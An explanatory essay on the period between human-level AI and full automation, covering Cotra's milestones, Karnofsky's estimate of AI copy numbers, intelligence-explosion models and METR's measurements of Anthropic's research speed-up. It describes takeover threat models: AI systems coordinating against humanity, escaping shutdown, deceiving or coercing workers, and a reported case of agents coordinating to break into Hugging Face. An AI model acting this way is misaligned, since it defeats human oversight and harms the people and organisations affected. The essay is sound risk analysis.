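# Loss of control to AI between human-level ability and full automation

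## What lies between human-level AI and full automation

Some years may pass between the point when AI systems can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do at computers and the point when machines can run mines, power plants and chip factories without human help. This intermediate period starts roughly with human-level AI and ends when AI systems no longer need human labour. People could lose control of AI before this period, at several points during it, or not at all.

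Most descriptions of this subject cover either the start or the end of the transition. At the start, people run the world and AI is one of their tools. At the end, automated factories build robots, the robots mine ore and repair power lines, and huge numbers of AI workers think faster than any person. It is easy to see who is in charge in each of these worlds, but comparing them does not show when control passes from people to AI. That might happen on the day the last human technician leaves the last power plant, or years earlier, while robots are still rare and every data centre has a human maintenance crew.

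Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay, made an early version of this complaint. It argued that discussion focused too much on systems as far above people as people are above mice, and too little on the period when AI only modestly exceeds human ability. People need to learn to manage systems smarter than themselves by the start of that period. Much of the safety work would also happen during it, helped, with luck, by failures serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. More recently, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview for his podcast, Patel (2026) summarised the view of Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. If that is right, whether people keep control may be settled before the robots needed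 for full automation arrive.

### The basic terms

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do at a computer, at a competitive cost. The cost matters because a system that did an engineer's job for a hundred times the engineer's salary would change very little. An essay from the GPT-4 period in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, used a stricter test. It set "expert-human level" at the point where one forward pass (a single run of the network's calculation, which yields roughly a word or part of a word) is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. Unlike that test, the looser definition includes weaker systems that match an expert by working longer, as long as their cost is competitive.

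Superhuman AI is clearly better than the best human experts across most intellectual work, and "superintelligence" refers to the upper end of that range. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* splits the range further. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research alone, while artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Both definitions cover only cognitive work, so a superintelligence could exist while people still do all the physical work.

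A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, but it can be weak. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they depend on. A country would already be in that position if its power grid and tax office ran on software that nobody could repair or switch off, even while everything worked.

AI takeover is a stronger condition, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human governments and institutions against people's will, whether or not people survive. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano described AI systems that are in charge on Earth, as humans are now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably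 likely that many people would die, but did not include this in the definition. His military comparison concerns hard power, the physical ability to compel or resist through weapons, armed forces, and control over power supplies and data centres. AI systems might hold this power through machines or through people who carry out their instructions.

AI production is the whole physical chain that makes and runs AI, including mines, chip equipment makers, chip factories, data centres and power plants. Full automation means that machines do all the intellectual and physical work in that chain. Forecasters give separate dates for full automation and superhuman ability. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date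 for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to happen before or after then.

Two kinds of acceleration could shorten the time between human-level AI and full automation. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research, which rapidly speeds up progress. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more of themselves, which accelerates physical output. Both are usually measured by doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double.

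### Self-sufficient AI

The clearest marker for the end of the intermediate period comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if, together with its chips, robots and industrial plant, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after the sudden death of every human.

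This is a demanding condition, as Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence. Machines wear out, so the AI systems would have to direct robots that repair and eventually replace the power stations, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could first run more copies on the same hardware by using smaller models and better code, but those savings would run out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centres and power sources for the chips. Over time they would also need substitutes for any resources that ran short, and defences against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. "Indefinitely" means until they meet hard physical limits. Cotra left out the likelihood that such a population would also train more capable successors, because she wanted a minimal threshold.

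Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a marker partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would lose the human labor they depended on. But she thought it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it before then, while people still did key physical jobs for them. The systems might get the missing infrastructure built by deceiving or coercing some of those people.

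In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the forecast with her, puts his median at fifty years.

### Capability and deployment

Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on both its capability, meaning what it could do if given the tools and access, and its deployment, meaning how much of the actual work it does. Either can change without the other. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that could build and maintain power plants through robots, while people still do that work themselves. If those people died, the AI systems would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed, and they might not manage it. The AI population would therefore not be self-sufficient, even though it had the ability to run the plants.

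Capability affects what a misaligned system could attempt, and deployment affects what it already operates when it makes the attempt. A highly capable model confined to a few servers and a mediocre one that runs a national power grid are both dangerous, but they require different precautions.

How far full automation could lag behind human-level AI is disputed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that factors beyond capability determine what happens in real use, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Cotra and Narayanan discussed one mechanism behind this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they improve, so developers must wait for the data, and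 the public may not want to supply it.

Cotra replies that the AI industry in particular is not a heavily regulated consumer business, that its culture favours new technology, and that AI companies already try to automate as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the raw ability existed, and adds that AI companies could buy or build the slower parts of their supply chain. This is persuasive for software and chip design, but less so for a quartz mine or a high-voltage line, which are further from the culture she describes and more like Narayanan's examples.

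### Three thresholds and six milestones

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, and a lot can change before AI reaches it. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) therefore proposed grading the automation of any sector by how much its output would fall if all the people in it vanished.

In farming, removing all the people would always have cut output by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied yields but still need operators. A sector reaches adequacy when this loss first drops below 100%, meaning that machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, though people may still be better at many of the subtasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy for anyone who wants to win as many games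 as possible per dollar, because adding a human partner raises the cost without improving play.

Each definition fits on one line of notation, where $Y(H,M)$ is a sector's output with people $H$ and machines $M$. A zero in place of $H$ or $M$ means the sector has no people or no machines, respectively.

- Adequacy: $Y(0,M) > 0$
- Parity: $Y(0,M) > Y(H,0)$
- Supremacy: $Y(0,M) > Y(H,M)$

As long as machines do not make people less productive, so that $Y(H,M) \ge Y(H,0)$, supremacy implies parity. Parity implies adequacy, since output cannot be negative. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines can each be nearly useless without the other. Modern farming, for example, would lose all its output without people and, by Cotra's estimate, well over 90% without machines, so it falls short of adequacy even though it depends almost completely on its machines.

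Any sector could go through these thresholds, but Cotra singled out AI research and AI production, which are likely to determine how fast the others do. Three thresholds in each of the two sectors make six milestones. Her medians for the two parity milestones appear in Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The other entries below follow the order and rough intervals she gave in April 2026.

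| | Adequacy | Parity | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly already past | Early 2030 | Within about a year of parity |
| AI production | After supremacy in AI research | Mid-2032 | Later, as AI and robots spread through the chain |

Cotra's reasoning for the second row, given in Planned Obsolescence, is that systems produced by automated AI research would learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, so they could quickly pick up robot control, mining and chip manufacture. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Production supremacy would be well beyond bare self-sufficiency. At that point, people would be worse than useless for practically any physical goal that an outsider could check, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems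 could trivially take over if they wanted to.

Greenblatt's own medians are later: early 2031 for parity in AI research, and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes the ability to win wars. He also warned against reading a waiting time off two medians. Each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and these long tails compound when one delay follows another, so that

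$$\text{median}(B) - \text{median}(A) > \text{median}(B - A).$$

His median dates for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects only about 1.75 years between them. If Cotra's estimates are similarly skewed, she would expect a shorter gap than the two and a half years between her parity dates.

Small differences in wording also matter. Greenblatt defines parity by comparing the effect of firing all the people with that of going back to the AI of 2020, a slightly different baseline from having no AI. In an earlier forecast, Cotra called AI research "fully automated" once firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a point somewhat beyond parity. AI research could be fully automated in that sense while every chip factory still employed human workers.

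### Five stages

Cotra's milestones describe what would happen if people disappeared. To track the risk of losing control, it also helps to know what people are still doing while they are present. The five provisional stages below describe this, and do not come from Cotra or any other single author.

1. People lead and AI assists. Researchers choose the problems and judge the results, and AI systems write much of the code. Without the people, AI research stops or nearly stops.
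2. AI does most AI research. This stage centres on research parity. Progress in software may be very fast, while chips and electricity still come from plants that people run.
3. AI directs human manual workers. AI systems hold the expertise and people supply the hands. In a conversation between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra imagined unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI system instructs them. Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hoped that people would refuse to live that way.
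4. Robots do most physical work but some people remain essential. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave a remainder that still needs a person on the spot, at a particular mine in Chile, for instance.
5. AI is self-sufficient. The people could vanish and the AI population would keep running and growing.

Stages 4 and 5 could look almost the same to people living through them. A chain in which robots do 99% of the work is below adequacy if the last 1% is indispensable, because its output without people would eventually fall to zero. A machine-run chain that made fewer chips each year than wore out would meet adequacy, since it would produce something, but it would shrink and so fall short of stage 5. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns of an ambiguous period when robots are everywhere, people do odd tasks here and there, and nobody is sure how replaceable those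 people are. Research adequacy could also pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AI systems as soon as they could barely manage it.

The stages can overlap, and sectors will not move through them together. A chip designer might hand most of its engineering to AI while the quarry that supplies its quartz still works much as it does today. Automation is also uneven within a single sector. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, modelled on a US government database of occupations, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. Stage 4 might be brief or might not happen. Cotra gives some weight to a scenario in which superhuman systems design tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and never need a large population of robots.

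In 2026 AI research is somewhere late in stage 1. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, judged that AI systems could already automate a major component of AI research and that they speed up the people who do it. He cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, which grew from about 30 seconds of skilled human work in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and has a stake in the claim, but Cotra reached a compatible view a month earlier. She thought that teams of AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Physical work is much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most of today's humanoid robots can do little useful work, and their buyers mostly want them for research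 or marketing.

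## How AI workers multiply and speed up AI research

Intellectual labour can grow faster than physical labour because a trained model is a file. A company can add an AI engineer by copying the model, with everything it has learned, onto a free chip, whereas it has to wait for a factory to build another robot. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel that a model can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an employee, and can have read far more than any person. He estimated that chip factories were already making tens of millions of advanced processors a year. If each ran software that learned as efficiently as people do, without major weaknesses, it could do the work of forty or more existing researchers. A field of tens of thousands of people would then have the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

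Software improvements also spread faster than hardware improvements. A better chip design only helps with chips made after it, but a company can use a faster way of running a model on every chip it already owns. AI labour could therefore multiply throughout stage 2, when AI does most AI research, even if people still ran every factory and power plant.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work that AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. The computation used in the largest training runs had risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. At such rates, AI labour could quickly go from negligible to dominant. If AI supplied 1% of the world's research effort and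 its contribution grew tenfold a year, it would match the human contribution two years later.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of how many AI workers there could be. His 2022 essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI must have a great deal of hardware, and can use it afterwards to run copies. The number of copies that the same amount of computation could run for a year is

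$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{run}} \times T}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the number of operations used in training, $c_{\text{run}}$ is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and $T$ is the number of seconds in a year, about $3.15 \times 10^7$.

Karnofsky assumed that training takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year, which he rounded to 300 million. This is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He treated it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

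Both inputs came from Cotra's report on how much computation human-level AI might need. Karnofsky chose values consistent with human-level AI arriving around 2036, and noted that Cotra's central assumptions would give even more copies. His formula also leaves out how long training took. If training lasted three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once as the formula gives, because they perform four times as many operations in a year as they did during training.

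More recent inputs to Karnofsky's formula give fewer copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), and that a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that pace, one copy needs about 0.8 to 5 trillion operations per second, far below Karnofsky's $10^{14}$. By a speculative outside estimate, training a frontier model in 2026 takes about $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandth of what he assumed. Putting these values into his formula gives 6 million to 38 million copies running for a year. This range is arithmetic rather than a published estimate, and it combines the computation used to train a 2026 model with the computation needed to run an older one.

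The number of copies also depends on how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work. On software tasks set by METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour the task would take a person. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour working day, which lowers the estimate to between 200,000 and 11 million copies.

Another approach leaves out training and starts from the number of tokens a company can generate. Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI's 2025 hardware. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues) applied it to a workforce of expert-level AI researchers, assuming that such systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

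| Estimate | Calculation | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | $10^{30}$ training operations, $10^{14}$ per second to run | About 300 million |
| Same formula, recent inputs (arithmetic) | $10^{27}$ training operations, human thinking pace | 6 to 38 million |
| Same formula, recent inputs (arithmetic) | $10^{27}$ training operations, tokens used on METR's tasks | 0.2 to 11 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's daily tokens divided by tokens per human workday | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
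| Chan and colleagues | $10^{13}$ tokens a day divided by tokens per researcher-day | 2 to 200 million |

These ranges are very wide, but even the lowest estimate is well above the number of people doing frontier AI research. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. The number of AI workers would also rise quickly on a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

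Epoch AI warns against treating its figure of 7 million as a count of employees. Many tasks are beyond current systems however much computation they use, so the figure applies only to work they can already do. If AI reached human level, the figure would become a real headcount.

### Objections to Karnofsky's scenario

Karnofsky used the calculation to argue that AI systems no smarter than human experts could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. He answered several objections. People could try to switch off the servers, but he expected a large AI population to find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by persuading people to rent property for it. Different companies and governments would have their own AI systems, but he thought this would not protect anyone if the systems on every side preferred to cooperate. He expected some warning signs, but pointed out that revolutions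 also give warnings and can still move too quickly to stop.

The answer about rival AI systems depends heavily on coordination, which Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument. There is now some evidence that copies of a model can coordinate without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves on a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But these agents all belonged to one company and were working on similar tests. Cooperation would be much harder between systems that competing companies had trained for different purposes.

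It is also doubtful that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. The workers would need tasks, managers and some way of combining their results, although AI managers might help. Many of their ideas would then need physical prototypes, safety trials and regulatory approval. These delays are a serious problem for Karnofsky's suggestion that the copies could soon build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. They matter less in AI research, where most of the work happens on computers and it is often easy to check whether a change helped.

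Karnofsky said little about politics. At 2021 hardware prices, a training run of $10^{30}$ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Governments would probably want control over anything that expensive and strategically important, and might put the copies to work on weapons. A rival could also catch up or attack before the leader had made much use of its advantage. These possibilities make his story of a single company with a huge private workforce less likely, but they don't make a large AI population any less dangerous.

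### When AI research feeds on itself

AI workers could have their largest early effect on AI research. Better AI systems would add more and better researchers, who would then build better systems. This loop also matters for control because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong, and some researchers expect the risk to peak at this stage. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing explosive growth in capability. Whether AI research causes such growth depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces.

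Shulman uses the history of computer chips as an example. Over the period he considered, computing power per dollar rose about a million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 20 doublings of performance for a little over four doublings of effort. Better chips did not produce more human researchers. If AI systems did the research, however, each doubling of computing power per dollar would double the number of researchers that a given budget could run, which is far more additional effort than the industry needed to keep improving chips. Chan and colleagues point out that the effort in this data was research spending, which paid for equipment as well as people, so extra labour alone would have achieved less.

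For software, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software, $E$ is the research effort, $\lambda$ is how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of $A$ is therefore $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. To keep this rate constant, $E^{\lambda}$ has to rise in proportion to $A^{\beta}$, so each doubling of effort can sustain $r = \lambda/\beta$ doublings of software quality.

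If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the chips run twice as many researchers, which doubles research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If $r$ is exactly 1, doublings come at a constant pace, and if it is below 1, each takes longer than the last. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone therefore requires each doubling of research effort to yield more than one doubling of software efficiency.

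Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues use, estimated $r$ from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

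By then research would be going more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation helps show how strong the effect could be, but it is a weak forecast. The 90% intervals for two of the three estimates extend well below 1, so the data are also consistent with progress slowing down after research is fully automated. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who published papers, which is a crude proxy for the work done inside AI companies. Economists have also tested this kind of equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, and it may not hold for much faster growth. Even if $r$ starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

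### Limited compute and other bottlenecks

A hundred million AI researchers would not be much use if they spent most of their time waiting for chips. AI research depends on experiments in which researchers train models with different methods and compare the results. These experiments need the same chips that run the AI researchers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. A company that used more of its computing capacity to run AI researchers would have less left to test their ideas.

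How much this matters depends on how large the experiments need to be. An analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, as Chan and colleagues report it, suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not remove the problem, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But if researchers can learn what they need from small models and extrapolate, a fixed stock of chips would allow many more useful experiments. Researchers already do this for some questions, but some methods only show their value at scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

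The compute problem also affects the evidence for $r$, because the estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some of the progress that the equation attributes to research effort may have come from the extra hardware, in which case $r$ would be lower once the hardware stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise $r$.

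Extra workers also cannot easily speed up some steps. A large training run can last three months or more, though developers can keep improving the model afterward. Training data could run short too. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow experiment.

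Automating part of a job does not speed up the rest of it. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and nothing else becomes faster, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning to argue that a large rise in Anthropic's code output does not necessarily mean an equally large rise in research progress, although some of his colleagues disagree. This limit is a good reason to be cautious about Anthropic's best-known figure, that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026.

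### How long a task AI can complete

Most measurements of AI research ability start with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Clark put it at about 12 hours. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could finish projects that take people several months.

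Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain, because some tasks had few successful human attempts or none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. So the rapid growth looks real on these tasks, but it would be unwise to put much weight on whether a model's horizon is 10 hours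 or 20.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks have mostly had answers that a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, and practice on problems with checkable answers may not teach it.

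In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the tasks AI could handle there were much shorter than the trend implied. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the main forecasts had predicted. His comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

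### How much faster AI research has become

AI with short horizons could still speed up research a lot, because researchers can benefit from an assistant that needs frequent correction. One of several measures Anthropic has offered of how much its own AI helps, described by Chan and colleagues, is the share of the company's research work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision. That share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calls this work that Claude "leads", and it used its own models to do the rating. The rise is hard to dismiss entirely, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 26% was important research.

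Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that its survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. By October, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR also gave these estimates very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

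In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in its private report, where it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

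METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is now the best available evidence. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that progress on the company's own benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

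METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer systems, including unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The benchmarks also favour tasks with checkable answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. A real acceleration still seems more likely than not, but "twice as fast" is a rough estimate for one company.

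Outsiders cannot properly check the measurement of the speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important measurements in the field.

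METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further. In comments quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Some specialists had expected much less acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

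Shulman had suggested that an intelligence explosion could begin around the point where AI contributes as much as the human researchers, so that a doubling of software efficiency that used to take eight months takes four. Anthropic may be near that point, though a benchmark index does not directly measure software efficiency. Doubling the pace of research would not be enough by itself, because the process would continue only if each new generation of models increased the speed-up again. In a July 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, Tom Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires AI to be able to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues judged that AI had not reached this threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

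Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, which is consistent with being late in stage 1. METR saw signs that AI would soon do more work fully autonomously, but by McCandlish's account it concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR found no evidence of a major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

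## How fast factories, mines and robots could be automated

METR's measurements cover research that people and AI systems do on computers. Mines, power plants and chip factories will probably take longer to automate, and that lag determines how long AI systems could be very capable while still depending on people for physical work. The most detailed account of how this automation could proceed is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They call it rough and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

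Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and they leave less data to learn from than office work, which produces documents and meeting notes. Robots also improve more slowly than software. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Even a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

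### Robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, up from 5,100 (GDN Online, 2026). BTW Media's *China accelerates humanoid robot production leading global shipment growth in 2025* (2026) reported that the largest maker, AgiBot, shipped 5,168 robots in 2025 and had about 39% of the market, which implies that manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 in all that year.

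Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the growth in humanoid robot shipments. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 shipments in China, then raised this to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 worldwide in 2026 and half a million in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a similar number for 2030, with shipments growing nearly 95% a year, or almost doubling annually.

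Sources disagree about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint Research found that 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics, while more than 60% went into entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reported that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. Different categories may explain some of the conflict, since a robot rented out for shows is arguably in commercial use. On Counterpoint's figures, only about 2,900 humanoids went to factories in six months, some of them probably for trials.

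Humanoids are also a small part of factory automation, which mostly relies on fixed arms and other specialised machines. Davidson and Hadshar say the world's total number of robots most recently took six years to double. Human builders can expand factory construction a lot within three years when there is money for it. American investment in manufacturing buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). Higher prices account for some of the rise, and expanding factory construction at this rate is still far from doubling all of industry every year.

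### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three phases. The first corresponds to stage 3, in which AI systems direct human manual workers. Besides instructing each worker, an AI system could use data from the workers' cameras and microphones to reorganise a factory or coordinate many people on a complicated building project. None of this needs better robots, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

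Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three improvements:

$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12 \approx 10$$

The first factor of 2 comes from raising ordinary workers towards the level of the best, who produce about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm. The factor of 3 comes from better management, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The second factor of 2 assumes that many people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar round the product, 12, to a tenfold increase in physical output. This gain can happen only once, because the number of people and how efficiently they can work are both limited.

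The tenfold estimate looks too high for industry as a whole. Some firms are so productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the factors counts some advantages twice. Extra workers also need equipment, so a chip factory that already runs day and night would not make twice as many chips with twice as many workers. The estimate is more plausible for construction, repairs and other work where labour is the main constraint. Even a threefold gain there would make a big difference, because people would have to build the first highly automated factories.

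### How quickly robot factories could copy themselves

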